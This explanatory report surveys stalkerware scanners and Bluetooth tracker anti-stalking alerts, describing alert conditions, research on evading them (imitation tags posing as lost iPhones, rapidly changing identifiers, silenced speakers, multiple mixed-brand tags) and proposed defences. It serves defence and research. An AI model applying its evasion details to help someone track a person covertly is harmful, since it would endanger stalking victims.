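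Email is a safe way to warn a victim only if the abuser can't read it. *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Tseng, Bellini and colleagues, 2020), a study of five online forums where people discussed monitoring a partner, describes abusers breaking into accounts as well as using spyware. Freed and colleagues found that other abusers already know the victim's passwords. Stalkerware can also show an abuser the emails on the phone, according to AV-Comparatives' *Android Stalkerware Test 2021* (2021). An abuser who still has the phone after installing stalkerware may be able to open the mail app and delete the warning.

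It would be safer for the person to open a new email account on another device and never use it on the monitored phone. But the security company would need the address before it found anything, and entering it on the monitored phone could reveal it, because some stalkerware records what the user types. People are best placed to set this up before anyone monitors them, when they have the least reason to do it.

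A scan can also run on a separate device. The Coalition Against Stalkerware's *SpyGuard vs. Stalkerware* describes a free program that runs on a small computer and creates a Wi-Fi network. When someone connects their phone to that network, the program checks the phone's internet traffic for signs of monitoring. The result appears on the computer, and the Coalition says the scan does not alert the abuser. The program needs spare equipment and somebody who can set it up, so a support organisation is more likely to use it than a person alone at home. The monitored phone would still send out its location on the way to that organisation's office.

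### What users thought a quiet scanner meant

Most scans find nothing, and people draw different conclusions from that. Fassl and colleagues read 518 German and English reviews of two security apps to learn why people trusted them. Some reviewers had used an app for years without incident and took this as proof that it worked. One felt much safer because the app had found nothing, while another called the same app a rip-off because it never seemed to do anything. A third knew that a former partner was still reading their messages, but the scanner had not found the cause.

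The apps encouraged some of this trust. Lookout kept a permanent notification on the screen saying that everything was OK. Anti Spy Mobile PRO sent a daily notice of its scan results, but the notice left out apps it classed as merely suspicious. When the researchers installed three spyware apps, Lookout identified all three. Anti Spy Mobile PRO identified one and classed the other two as suspicious, so its daily notice would not have mentioned them.

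Some reviewers tested a scanner themselves with a harmless test file or a spyware app they knew of. Fassl and colleagues think this can mislead people even more, because one success is little evidence that the scanner will catch other stalkerware, and people trust what they have checked themselves. They considered tests by certified labs the safest guide available. The study covers two apps as they were in 2020, and it relies on reviews, which are often written by people who are unusually pleased or angry. Its point that a scan can find nothing on a phone that has stalkerware still holds, given that the default scanner on many Android phones missed eight of 17 popular stalkerware apps in 2025.

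### Why detections have fallen

Detection statistics are similarly ambiguous. Kaspersky's *The State of Stalkerware in 2019* (2020) reports that 40,386 of the company's mobile users had stalkerware on their phones in 2018, and 67,500 did in 2019. By 2021 the number had fallen to about 32,700, according to the Coalition Against Stalkerware (2022). In 2023 it was 31,031, up 5.8% from 2022 according to IT-Online.

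Kaspersky's *Half of adults have experienced tech-enabled abuse, but most don’t recognize it* (2026) gives the newest figure, just over 34,000 for 2024–2025. That figure must cover both years together, because the company's five-year total of 127,000 doesn't add up otherwise. The yearly number has therefore fallen to about 17,000, a quarter of what it was in 2019.

Such a fall could occur because there is less stalkerware or because scanners recognise it less often. It could also occur because fewer phones run Kaspersky's scanner, which may be the case now that the app is not on Google Play. The count depends on the definition of stalkerware too. Kaspersky's *The State of Stalkerware in 2023* explains that the company counts only apps that meet the Coalition's criteria, on phones whose owners have agreed to share data. If a seller turns a spying app into a parental-control app that falls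 outside those criteria, its users drop out of the statistics even if they keep monitoring the same people.

Avast, another security company, reported that the risk of encountering stalkerware rose 239% over three years, according to the Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Report shows stalkerware is not declining*. Kaspersky's count, by contrast, fell during much of that time. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* notes that a May 2024 breach at a single seller exposed almost 2.4 million email addresses. Not every address belongs to someone who installed the app, but the number is so much larger than Kaspersky's that Kaspersky's detections must be a small fraction of the total.

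EFF thinks the market may really have shrunk. It points out that AV-Comparatives tested 20 distinct stalkerware products in 2021 and 17 in 2025, and that many apps now on sale are versions of the same underlying product. A difference of three is weak evidence, and Kaspersky found 33 new families of stalkerware in 2024 and 2025, though some of those could be short-lived or have few users. EFF speculates that the causes could be closer attention from regulators and competition from cheap Bluetooth trackers. If trackers are a cause, part of the fall comes from people switching tools, because a jealous partner who only wants to know where someone goes can hide a tag in that person's car without ever touching their phone.

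## Bluetooth trackers: altered tags, imitation tags and the rules that trigger an alert

Someone who hides a tag in another person's bag doesn't need to handle that person's phone, so they usually have no chance to switch off its warnings. To avoid an alert, they need a tag that the phone's rule for detecting suspicious tags doesn't cover. The rule must have exceptions, because a train carriage can hold dozens of strangers' tags that aren't being used to track anyone. Most people who evade alerts do it by making a tag fit one of those exceptions.

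### Four conditions for an alert

*PRIVACYSHIELD* (Hofhammer, Antonioli and Payer, USENIX Security 2026) describes four conditions that must all hold before a phone shows an alert.

1. The device identifies itself as a tag. Lost iPhones and MacBooks use Apple's finding network too and send almost the same broadcast, but phones give no warning about them.
2. The tag is apart from its owner. A tag on the keys of someone sitting next to their own phone is probably just on their keys.
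3. The phone detects the tag for long enough. This rules out people who pass in the street.
4. The tag moves with the person. A colleague's tag can spend all day two desks away without following anybody.

The first condition probably exists because Apple considered an iPhone too expensive and bulky to hide in a stranger's coat, as Hofhammer and colleagues suggest.

Heinrich, Bittner and Hollick (2022), in *AirGuard*, worked out how the iPhone applied such a rule in December 2021. Every two to five minutes, the phone checked the tags it had detected in the previous 15 minutes. By default, a tag became suspect once it had travelled with the phone for 10 minutes and 840 metres while the phone's owner was walking or driving. A tag also became suspect if it was present at two consecutive stops the owner made. Apple can change these values without telling anyone, so they may be different now.

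The iPhone warned its owner about a suspect tag soon after the owner got home, if the tag was still with them. If the owner stayed out, the phone delayed the warning, sometimes for hours. The likely reason is that most strangers' tags are gone by the time a person gets home, so waiting avoids many false alarms.

### Why tags change their identifiers

A tag broadcasts an identifier, which a phone uses to recognise a tag it has detected before. If the identifier never changed, anyone with a Bluetooth receiver could use it to track the tag's owner. An AirTag near its owner therefore changes its identifier about every 15 minutes.

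Frequent identifier changes would also prevent an alert. If a hidden tag changed its identifier every 15 minutes during an hour's journey, the monitored person's phone would record four different tags, none of them for long enough to seem suspicious. An AirTag separated from its owner therefore keeps the same identifier for 24 hours, although this means a stranger could recognise a lost bag by its tag for up to a day.

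Makers have struck this balance differently. Heinrich, Würsching and Hollick (2024) found in *Please Unstalk Me* that two brands' tags never changed their Bluetooth address. This makes the tags easy to recognise, but someone could also use the address to identify an innocent owner over several years. Another brand's tags kept changing their identifiers every 15 minutes for about eight hours after leaving the owner, so during that time software would have had trouble telling that it was detecting the same tag.

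### What a tag reveals before the alert

Hofhammer and colleagues carried an iPhone together with an AirTag that was already separated from its owner. An alert appeared after about three kilometres and 30 minutes, although the caption to their picture of an alert gives 40 minutes.

Suppose a man slips such a tag into a colleague's coat at work, and she leaves at 5:30 pm to walk three kilometres home. The tag identifies itself as a tag and is away from his phone, so the first two conditions hold. By 5:45, her phone has detected the same identifier for 15 minutes over 1.5 kilometres, which is not enough to trigger an alert. At 6:00, the third and fourth conditions also hold, and the alert appears at about the time she gets home.

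Her own phone has meanwhile been reporting the tag's position. In the researchers' tests, a single iPhone sent a report every five to ten minutes, so the man would have three to six points along her route even if she passed nobody. Other people's iPhones would probably have added more. He now knows which way she walks home and roughly where she lives.

This evasion breaks only the third condition, and only for half an hour, but it takes no skill and works with an unaltered tag. It may be enough for someone who wants a home address. If she lived closer to work, the phone might catch the tag sooner by checking the places where she stops, but the tag would already be in her home.

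A shorter distance would also cause more false alarms. When the researchers left a tag in one place, some reports put it up to 500 metres away. With a threshold of 300 metres, a tag on a neighbour's shelf could appear to be moving. The researchers think this is why Apple requires such a long distance.

### Tags that pass as something else

The broadcasts in Apple's and Google's finding networks carry no proof of which device sent them. Someone with the right knowledge can therefore build an imitation tag, a device whose position the network reports even though no tag maker produced it.

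An imitation tag can avoid meeting the first condition by broadcasting as a lost iPhone. The monitored person's phone detects the broadcast and passes on the position, but does not classify the device as a possible tracker. Of the five steps of an alert, the judgement fails, although the trace and the sensing both work. An imitation tag can also avoid meeting the third and fourth conditions by changing its identifier so often that the phone registers a series of different tags, none of which stays long enough or travels far enough to meet them.

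In February 2022, Fabian Bräunlein, co-founder of the Berlin company Positive Security, showed that this works outside a laboratory. He tracked a consenting iPhone user for five days, long enough to learn somebody's weekly routine, and the phone never showed an alert. His imitation tag kept broadcasting new identifiers and had no speaker, according to PortSwigger's *AirTag clone bypassed Apple's tracking-protection features, claims researcher*. A manual scan with AirGuard, a free tracker-detection app from the Technical University of Darmstadt, did find the tag. The test had only one volunteer and doesn't show how often stalkers do this.

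Apple had announced improvements earlier that month, including louder sounds, a better way to locate a hidden tag and changes to the alert rule. Bräunlein told PortSwigger that none of them would stop an imitation tag. Google began to warn Android users about AirTags in August 2023, and the joint alerts followed in May 2024. These changes extended alerts to many more people but did little about devices designed to avoid being identified as tags.

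The weakness with imitation iPhones has lasted for years. Other researchers had reported it to Apple by 2021, and Heinrich and colleagues confirmed it in the iPhone software of December 2021. For their 2023 study *Track You*, Shafqat, Gerzon and colleagues made an imitation that copied a real AirTag's broadcast but avoided triggering the alert rule. Apple's ordinary app still showed the imitation's position four months later, although a real tag would have changed its identifier every day. An imitation iPhone that Hofhammer and colleagues tested for their 2026 paper still triggered no alert.

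*Okay Google, Where's My Tracker?* describes four ways to get around the tracking detection in Google's network, according to the German cybersecurity centre ATHENE.

Delano and colleagues warn that ordinary devices can mimic tags, citing work by Chen and colleagues on broadcasts that pass for a MacBook's. If software did this on the monitored person's own laptop, they would have no separate tag to find. Operating systems can make this harder by limiting which programs may send such broadcasts.

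Sources disagree about how much skill imitation takes. Hofhammer and colleagues, who are security researchers and may find such work easier than most people, call these evasions low-effort, while Delano and colleagues call them moderately complex. In 2022, Heinrich and colleagues wrote that a tag with rapidly changing identifiers required advanced knowledge and that nobody could buy one ready-made. That was probably a real barrier for a typical jealous partner, but it would quickly disappear if somebody started selling finished devices, as had already happened with silenced tags.

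### Silenced tags

An AirTag that has been away from its owner for long enough makes a sound when it moves. The delay was originally three days. By 2024 it was a random interval of 8 to 24 hours, after which the tag sounded for 15 seconds every six hours, according to *Stop Following Me!* (Turk and Hutchings, 2024). Someone who gets an alert can also trigger the sound to find the tag.

Disabling the speaker does not affect any of the four conditions, so the monitored person's phone should still show an alert. The person then learns that a tag is travelling with them but cannot find it by sound. Someone without a compatible phone is worse off, because the sound was the only warning they could have had.

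Altering a tag this way takes some technical skill, according to Delano and colleagues. But by early 2022 people were selling silenced AirTags online, as Heinrich and colleagues noted, so buyers didn't need that skill.

Even a working speaker is easy to muffle. Turk and Hutchings measured five brands of tag at 85 to 96 decibels in the open, but only 36.5 to 54 decibels when the tags were inside a bag five metres away. Background noise was 34 decibels, and ordinary speech is about 60.

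Apple (2026) announced a second version of the AirTag on 26 January, with a speaker 50% louder than the first version's. The louder speaker should help people who are looking for an unaltered tag under a car seat. An early teardown showed that the new speaker is harder to remove, but the repair company iFixit later took a tag apart and could still silence it, according to MacRumors' *iFixit Shares AirTag 2 Teardown, Here's What's New* (2026). The presenter of iFixit's video had expected Apple to add a way to detect a disabled speaker, but concluded that the speaker is "still easy to disable", as quoted by 9to5Mac. Apple's announcement mentions alerts on both phone systems and identifiers that change often, but no check on whether the speaker works.

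### Several tags, several makes and Tile's anti-theft mode

The person doing the monitoring can also hide more than one tag. In one of the composite scenarios by Delano and colleagues, a computer science student gets an alert, finds a tag in their backpack and believes the acquaintance who claims to have dropped it there. A second tag is in the student's car, which they have not driven for a week. The phone worked correctly, but finding the first tag led the student to think the matter was settled.

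Using tags of different brands can defeat the sensing step, because a phone or app may recognise one brand and ignore another. In February 2023, Turk and Hutchings gave five brands of tag to the users of three phones. The iPhone warned its user about the AirTag after 5 hours and 41 minutes, but never about another tag that used Apple's network. On one Android phone, AirGuard found two of the five tags within 25 minutes, but on the other it found none. The test was very small, with three people going about ordinary days, and it predates the joint alerts. However, Delano and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that phones still differ in which brands they can scan for. Buying a second brand takes no skill, but choosing one that a particular phone will miss takes some knowledge.

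Tile deliberately lets owners hide a tag from Scan and Secure, the feature in its app that lets people look for unfamiliar Tile tags. This anti-theft mode is meant to keep a thief from discovering the tag in a stolen bag. To turn it on, an owner must submit official identification and a selfie, and accept a $1 million penalty for misuse (Shafqat et al.; Delano et al.).

Delano and colleagues object that these checks help only if the monitored person finds the tag, which the mode makes less likely. They seem right about detection, though the checks may still deter a few people who expect to be caught, and could help the police identify the owner if the tag is found by chance. But the threat of a lawsuit is a poor substitute for a warning to someone who is being followed now.

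Turk and Hutchings argue that makers have to choose between catching thieves and warning people who are being stalked, because a phone cannot tell whether a tag is following a thief or a stalking victim. Apple says AirTags are for lost items and has mostly chosen to warn people. When Shafqat and colleagues marked some of their AirTags as lost, nearby phones still showed alerts for them.

### The threat table of August 2026

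Delano and colleagues list 14 threats to the common standard that the IETF group is writing, rate each one, and say whether anything can be done about it. Some concern the privacy of tag owners, and two concern other kinds of monitoring (GPS trackers and the use of a person's own tag against them).

| Threat | Impact | Likelihood | Risk | Mitigation available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several tags used on one person | Medium | High | High | Yes |
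| Listening for a tag's broadcasts | Medium | High | Medium | Partial |
| Physically altered tag | High | Medium | Medium | Partial |
| Altered software inside a tag | High | Low to medium | High | Partial |
| Monitoring person disables the hidden tag | Medium | Medium | Medium | Partial |
| Tracking through the monitored person's own tag | High | Medium | High | Partial |
| Disabling alerts on the monitored person's phone | High | Medium | Medium | Partial |
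| Disabling the monitored person's own tag | Medium | Medium | Medium | Partial |
| Imitation tag | High | Medium | High | Partial |
| Imitation phone that sends commands to tags | High | Medium | High | Partial |
| Imitation phone that sends false reports to the network | Medium | Low to medium | Low | Partial |
| Replaying a tag's broadcast somewhere else | Medium | High | Medium | Partial |
| Tags of different makes | High | Medium | Medium | No |
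| GPS tracker | High | Medium | High | Partial |

Only one threat has a mitigation marked as available, which is for phones to scan for several tags at once. One has none, and twelve have partial mitigations, though "partial" covers a wide range. Delano and colleagues say many mitigations exist for false reports to the network, while for imitation tags they hope for better authentication and software that spots unusual behaviour.

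The single "no" is also not entirely final. They write that makers could solve the problem of mixed brands by adopting the common standard and following it closely. But the standard is still unfinished, and every tag maker would have to choose to use it. Hofhammer and colleagues report that Apple and Google do not yet use the broadcast format that the two companies proposed.

Three specialists assigned the ratings using their own judgement, not case numbers. They gave physically altered tags and imitation tags the same high impact and medium likelihood, yet rated the first a medium risk and the second a high one. The table is useful for seeing what the standard has to deal with, but it is a poor guide to what a monitored person is most likely to face, which is probably an ordinary, unaltered tag.

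### How often the alert arrives

The best evidence on ordinary tags comes from an experiment in *Will our Colleagues Detect the AirTag?* (Gerhardt, Fassl and Krombholz, 2024). Fifty colleagues at a German research centre, half with iPhones and half with Android phones, each carried an AirTag for two days or until their phone warned them.

All 25 iPhones showed an alert, but only 14 of the 25 Android phones (56%) did. The researchers found no pattern in the models or software versions that explained which Android phones showed one. Because the groups were small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 100% for iPhones and from about 35% to 75% for Android phones. The difference between them is still too large to be explained by chance.

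Among the phones that gave an alert, the median wait was 4 hours on iPhones and 4 hours 30 minutes on Android. The two medians are close partly because the Android figure leaves out the 11 phones that gave no alert. If those 11 are counted as the slowest, the median for all 25 Android phones is the wait on the second slowest of the 14 that gave an alert.

Other researchers have measured very different waits.

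| Study | Phones tested | Wait before an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich and colleagues | One iPhone, software of December 2021 | 1 h 45 min with the tag in a pocket, 4 h 14 min in a backpack, no alert for a car |
| Shafqat and colleagues | Three iPhones, software of late 2022 | About 8 h when out during the day, about 30 min after 11 pm, within 10 min of arriving home |
| Turk and Hutchings | One iPhone, February 2023 | 5 h 41 min, shortly after joining the home Wi-Fi |
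| Gerhardt and colleagues | 25 iPhones, software of late 2023 | 1 to 24 h, median 4 h |
| Hofhammer and colleagues | iPhone, paper of 2026 | About 30 min and 3 km |

Much of this variation reflects when people went home. Most of the colleagues in the German experiment got their alert after they got home, so a four-hour wait may mean only that somebody took the tag at lunchtime and left work in the late afternoon. The 30-minute wait in the newest test could mean that Apple has made the rule faster, but one test is not enough to establish that.

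Delaying the alert until the monitored person is home reduces false alarms but gives away the address before any warning. Gerhardt and Fassl (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Location Tracking*, describe this disclosure as an unintended consequence of a deliberate design. The delay does less harm when a former partner already knows the address, but if a woman has moved away to escape him, it may reveal the fact she most needed to hide.

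Heinrich and colleagues attached tags to a car, drove it for half an hour, left it for three and a half hours and drove it again. The iPhone never showed an alert. They suspect that it deleted its record of any tag it had not detected for 15 minutes, so each drive started a new count. The test used 2021 software, and people have since received alerts about tags in cars, including the woman in Volusia County. Missed alerts in cars still matter because cars were the most common hiding place for misused trackers in a survey of 5,253 people by Heinrich, Würsching and Hollick, ahead of backpacks and purses.

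Alerts are probably less reliable in everyday use than in the experiment with 50 colleagues, because the researchers made sure that every phone had the right settings. They report that many participants would otherwise have received no alert. Some had switched off Bluetooth or location services for unrelated reasons, without knowing that this also stopped the alerts. The Android results come from the first months of Google's alerts, which may have improved since.

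### What people do with the alert

People may ignore an alert even when it reaches them. In a second study, Gerhardt and Fassl's team gave 19 people a disguised AirTag and told them that the research was about activity tracking. Most got an alert within a day, and the team then interviewed them about how they had interpreted it. *AirTag-Facilitated Stalking Protection* reports that many disregarded the warning altogether.

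The wording may be partly to blame. The alert says that an AirTag is moving with the phone's owner and that the tag's owner can see its location, but not that somebody may be following the phone's owner. People who have not heard of AirTags have to work that out themselves. One participant thought of switching off their phone, but the tag would still have reported its location through other people's phones. People who understood the technology mostly tried to find the tag by its sound. When the researchers asked participants to find an AirTag in the boot of a car, many struggled to hear it, and some could not tell whether the sound came from the tag or from their phone.

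Anti-stalking features do not necessarily help even people who expect to be tracked. Turk and Hutchings worked with a student society whose members hunt one another in a term-long game. Ninety-one players agreed that others might track them, and 40 of them received tags to use. The players had good reason to search for tags, yet they rarely used the anti-stalking features and found them of little help. The game did not reproduce the fear of a real case, but no abuser was reading the players' phones, so it was in some ways an easy test of the features.

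### AirGuard and the price of a stricter rule

AirGuard's rule has fewer exceptions. The Darmstadt researchers released the app for Android in August 2021, when Android had no alerts of its own. The first version scanned about every 15 minutes and warned the user once it had detected a device three times, over at least 30 minutes and 400 metres. It did not wait for the user to get home or ignore devices whose signals identified them as iPhones or MacBooks.

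In the comparison with the iPhone, AirGuard found the tags in the pocket and the backpack within about 35 minutes, and the ones on the car during the second drive. It also found an imitation tag in all three places, which the iPhone never did. Imitations that changed their identifiers more than once an hour could still avoid triggering AirGuard's automatic warnings.

When tens of thousands of people used the app, many of its warnings were probably false. Over six weeks from December 2021, users who had agreed to share data came across more than three million devices from Apple's finding network, including about 160,000 tags or similar accessories. The app sent 2,494 warnings to 1,325 people, and accessories caused only 29% of them. Nearly all the rest must have come from ordinary Apple devices or from imitation tags, which look the same in the data. Heinrich, Bittner and Hollick think most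 of these were false alarms, since an iPhone or a MacBook is impractical to hide on somebody. Users marked 97 warnings as false, and 85 of those concerned such devices.

Apple has most likely kept this exception, which researchers have criticised since 2021, to avoid false alarms. If iPhones warned people about every lost iPhone and closed MacBook nearby, imitation tags could no longer avoid alerts by posing as those devices, but most of the warnings would be about devices in other people's luggage.

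By 2024 AirGuard had more than 200,000 active installations and also detected tags from Tile, Samsung and Chipolo. Heinrich and colleagues report that it was sending about 1,400 alarms a day. That figure is how often the rule applied, and nobody knows how many of the people alerted had a stalker. For example, a passenger who switches off Bluetooth on an aeroplane can cause a false alarm, because their own tag looks abandoned for the whole flight.

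The survey gives a better idea of how common the problem is, though it depends on what people remember and on who chose to answer. About 19% of respondents said they had experienced stalking, and 8.5% said someone had tracked their location. Some of that tracking may not have involved Bluetooth tags.

The researchers have since raised AirGuard's threshold for sending an alert. Its normal setting now requires a tag to appear in three separate places over at least 60 minutes, twice the original time. People who feel at risk can choose a setting that requires only two places and 30 minutes but produces more false alarms.

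## Repairs to tracker alerts and what each one costs

AirGuard's developers could change only their own app. Other repairs would change the tags, the finding networks or the location reported to a stalker. Most of these need the cooperation of Apple, Google or another company that runs a network, and several would make tags worse for people who use them honestly.

### Proving that a tag is genuine

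Imitation tags work because most finding networks accept any broadcast in the right format. *SoK* (Kumar, Ortega Pérez and colleagues, 2026) compared the networks of Apple, Google, Samsung and Tile, drawing on 40 academic papers and nine industry documents. Only Tile's network shuts imitations out, because its server checks that someone has registered a tag before giving them its location, and nobody can register an imitation.

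Tile can make this check because its server keeps a list of which identifiers belong to which owner. The server also receives positions in readable form, so the company could track its customers through their tags. Apple built its network to prevent itself from tracking customers this way, so its server has no list to check a tag against.

Blind My, which Travis Mayberry and two colleagues proposed in 2023, would let Apple check tags without keeping such a list. As Kumar and colleagues describe it, when the owner sets up a tag, the owner's phone calculates every identifier the tag will use. The phone disguises the identifiers and sends them to Apple with the period when each is valid. Apple's server checks the periods and signs the identifiers without learning what they are. It later gives out positions only for signed identifiers. An imitation tag that changed its identifier every few minutes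 would lack signatures for most of its identifiers, so the person who planted it would get few positions or none.

The proposal would not by itself end the exemption for lost iPhones. Apple would also have to change how people set up tags and look them up. *Finding Tracking Tags* (Fossaceca and Rescorla, 2024), a draft for the IETF working group, included signatures of this kind.

Hofhammer and colleagues suggest a simpler check, in which Apple would release positions only to devices that can prove they are running Apple's own app. That would stop people from looking up imitation tags with homemade software, but it would not have blocked the imitation tag that Shafqat and colleagues made in 2023, because Apple's ordinary app showed its position.

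A tag could also sign each broadcast, which Delano and colleagues hope would make imitation harder. If the signature changed over time, replaying an old recording of a genuine tag would stop working too. But a tag has to run for about a year on a coin battery, and the older Bluetooth format that many tags use has room for only 31 bytes per broadcast. Kumar and colleagues describe two academic designs in which the tag exchanges messages with each phone that finds it. One drains the battery faster, and the other gives the tag a permanent identifier that nearby phones can read, so a stranger could use it to follow the tag's owner.

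### Speakers and software inside the tag

A tag could check that its speaker is still connected by measuring the speaker's impedance (its resistance to alternating current), which changes if someone disconnects it. Delano and colleagues mention this check but expect limited benefit, because someone with physical access to the tag may be able to defeat the check too. The tag's maker would have to build in the test and decide what happens when a tag fails it, such as disabling the tag.

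Even a perfect check that the speaker works would not help if somebody had muffled it. Silenced tags still set off alerts, so the check would mainly help people who are searching for a tag or have no compatible phone.

Someone who can't find a tag would benefit more from a way to switch it off from their phone. No current tag allows this. Delano and colleagues say that a tag should obey such a command only if it can confirm that somebody is probably using it to track someone, and that the phone has already tried other ways of finding it. Without those conditions, a thief could switch off the tag in a stolen bag, and an abuser could disable a victim's own tags to harass them.

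The planned IETF standard would also require each tag to verify its firmware, or built-in software, and run only its maker's versions. This should stop most people from reprogramming a genuine tag to change its identifier too often. It would not affect imitation tags, which never ran the maker's software. Makers would also need a way to update tags already in use. Delano and colleagues expect reprogramming to be rare because it takes great skill, but more common once somebody finds a flaw and shares a ready-made way to exploit it.

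### Earlier alerts

An ordinary tag can reveal a home address in the half hour before an alert, so Hofhammer and colleagues want phones to warn people sooner. They accept that this would cause more false alarms, and suggest letting people permanently silence a tag they know to be harmless. Because tags change their identifiers, the tag's owner would have to share the upcoming ones with the other person's phone. This would help a couple who share a car, but an abusive partner who knows the phone's passcode could also use it to silence a tag he had hidden.

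Delano and colleagues propose a confidence score in place of a single threshold. A tag that a phone detects once in a café would get a low score and at most a mild notice. The score would rise if the same tag kept appearing in different places. People could also adjust the sensitivity, since the danger from a stalker often rises and falls over time. A mild early notice might help someone who already fears a former partner, but other people would probably learn to ignore such notices.

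They also want a record of each time the tag's owner looked up its position while it was close to the monitored person. This would show that somebody was watching, whereas an alert shows only that a tag is nearby. The company running the finding network would have to supply the record.

### Two kinds of privacy

Changing a tag's identifier often makes it harder for strangers to track the tag's owner, but also harder for a person's phone to detect a tag that somebody has planted on them.

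Under today's compromise, a tag changes its identifier less often while it is away from its owner, and this affects more than lost property. Eldridge, Beck and colleagues (2024) found in *Abuse-Resistant Location Tracking* that many honest people routinely carry tags in this less private state, partly because people who share property can't easily pair one AirTag with several phones. The same person may also need protection both from a tag that a stalker plants on them and from a stalker who tries to follow the tag on their keys.

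Eldridge and colleagues eased this conflict by designing a tag whose signals a phone can link only after receiving many of them. A planted tag stays near the monitored person's phone long enough for this to happen, but a stranger's receiver usually picks up a passing tag only briefly. The method is a form of secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that only someone with enough pieces can recover it.

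1. Once a day, the tag picks a secret number that serves as its identity for that day.
2. The tag hides the number in the equation of a random curve. Two points are enough to determine a straight line and three to determine a parabola, while more complicated curves need more points. Anyone with too few points learns nothing about the secret.
3. Each time the tag changes its identifier, it also broadcasts a new point on the curve. The points carry no label, so someone with too few of them can't even tell whether two came from the same tag.
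4. A phone keeps the points it has received from all nearby tags in the past hour, without sending them to Apple or anyone else. Every few minutes it searches the mixture for a large set of points that fit one curve.
5. If the phone finds such a set, it recovers the tag's secret number and can use it to contact the tag and help the person find it.

In the version that Eldridge and colleagues recommend, the tag broadcasts a new point every four seconds, or 900 an hour. Up to 591 points reveal nothing, so an honest owner stays protected through about 39 minutes of continuous listening. The monitored person's phone needs 825 points, or 92% of an hour's broadcasts.

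The two numbers differ because the phone has to pick one tag's points out of a mixture. To make this easier, the tag uses several curves at once and splits the secret among them. If the phone holds N points in all, the tag uses c curves, and t is the largest number of points that reveals nothing, then the phone needs roughly this many points from one tag:

N − (c / (c + 1)) × (N − t)

With N = 3,150, c = 10 and t = 591, the result is about 824. If more tags are nearby, N rises and the phone needs more points from each tag. But a tag sends only 900 points an hour, so the designers would have to lower t, which would protect an honest owner for less time.

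The figure of 3,150 allows for three tags that stay with the phone for the whole hour, plus passing tags that together send half as many points as one of those three. Allowing for six tags that stay would cut the protected time from 39 minutes to 22. The designers have to set this limit in advance, and if more tags than that stay with the phone, it can't identify any of them. Harmless tags also count towards the limit, so a long train journey next to other people's lost luggage might hide a planted tag.

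Nobody has shown how well the scheme works in such places. Eldridge and colleagues counted AirTag broadcasts in several public areas, but they tested detection on simulated broadcasts with at most three persistent tags. In the hardest case, a laptop took about 25 seconds to detect that a tag was following someone, and a small, cheap computer took six minutes. With a new point every minute instead of every four seconds, both computers took less than two seconds. Tests support the accuracy of the researchers' search method, but they have not proved that it always works. Two years later, Delano and colleagues still listed its behaviour with several tags present as a question for further work.

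The scheme would also be hard to adopt. Tags would have to broadcast twice as often as AirTags do, which Kumar and colleagues say would halve their battery life. Phones would need new software, and an imitation tag that ignored the new rules could still escape detection. The monitored person would not be warned any sooner, since detection takes an hour, compared with 30 minutes in the newest test of an iPhone. The scheme would mostly benefit honest tag owners, who would no longer have to give up a day's privacy so that phones can detect stalkers.

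### Showing the stalker a false position

Hofhammer and colleagues also built PrivacyShield, a defence that doesn't need any company's permission. It leaves the tag in place and makes the stalker's map show the wrong location.

An app on the monitored person's phone picks up the broadcasts of nearby tags and sends copies to a server. Relays, which are small transmitters in other places, fetch the copies and rebroadcast them. Phones near a relay process the copy as if it came from the real tag and report that the tag is there. If these reports outweigh the true ones, the stalker sees the relay's position.

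The app works without first classifying a tag as suspicious, so it can protect someone during the half hour before an alert. It should also work against imitation tags for the same reason, although the prototype handles only AirTags. But the monitored person has to know about the app and install it beforehand, and an abuser who checks the phone could see it.

The researchers tested the system with one AirTag and a relay about four kilometres away. They varied how often the relay repeated the signal and how many iPhones were near each place. An AirTag itself broadcasts about once every two seconds. This is what the stalker's app showed, according to the paper's summary of results:

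| Phones near the tag | Phones near the relay | One repeat every 2 seconds | 1 repeat a second | 2 repeats a second | 5 repeats a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No new position | Jumped between both places | Relay's position | Relay's position |
| About 70 | 1 | True position | True position | True position | True position |
| About 70 | 2 | True position | Jumped between both places | Relay's position | Relay's position |

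In another test, the researchers put the relay in a crowded place with about 70 phones nearby, while only one phone was near the AirTag. The app always showed the relay's position, even when the relay sent the signal no more often than the AirTag did.

The results in the last row of the table are uncertain because the paper contradicts itself. According to its text, with two phones near the relay, the position jumped between the two places when there were at least two repeats a second, while slower repeats left the true position on the map. The researchers count jumping as a success because the stalker can't rely on the map. It is a poor result for the monitored person, since the map still shows the true position some of the time and the jumps show the stalker that something is wrong.

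*A Relay a Day Keeps the AirTag Away* (Gegenhuber, Strobl and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in an independent test. When the researchers repeated an AirTag's signal in another country, Apple's app alternated between the true and false positions. The method therefore works over long distances, but the evidence that it can hide someone in a busy street is weak. As a remedy, the researchers propose putting relays in stations and airports, where many phones would report the false position.

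Honest owners can also be harmed, because the owner of a lost bag may see a false position while a protected person is near it. The relays could probably keep misleading the owner for much of a day after the person leaves, since the server treats a copied signal as valid for 24 hours after the app detects it. Hofhammer and colleagues, who built the server, say the effect ends as soon as the tag and the person separate. They acknowledge that a thief could also run the app to hide stolen goods. Gegenhuber and colleagues present the same technique mainly as an attack that keeps people from recovering their property.

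The false position has to be believable, because a stalker who notices the deception may turn to something worse. If a woman in New York appears to be in San Francisco ten minutes after leaving work, the person following her will know something is wrong. The other end of Manhattan would be more plausible, but providing nearby false positions requires many relays. Hofhammer and colleagues estimate that each relay would cost about $15. A former partner who knows her address and working hours could still check the map against what he knows. The system also does nothing against GPS trackers.

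The researchers' advice to Apple conflicts with their own system, PrivacyShield. They recommend that the app warn a tag's owner when the tag's reported positions jump impossibly fast. This would help honest owners whose tags somebody is relaying, but it would also reveal to a stalker that the monitored person is using PrivacyShield. The researchers call PrivacyShield a stopgap until the companies redesign their networks, but a partial redesign like this could make it more dangerous to use.

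Hofhammer and colleagues argue that they break no agreement with Apple, because their system never contacts Apple's servers and the iCloud terms don't mention tag broadcasts. Their university's ethics board approved the experiments, in which they repeated only their own tags' signals. This doesn't settle whether someone who misdirects a stranger's tag could be liable to its owner, which may differ between countries.

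### Quieter tags for catching thieves

Some tag owners would prefer fewer alerts, because a thief who gets one can throw the tag away before the owner or the police arrive. Tile's anti-theft mode is meant for these owners. *Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol* (2025) describes the mode's identity checks as an accountability mechanism meant to discourage people from using it for stalking.

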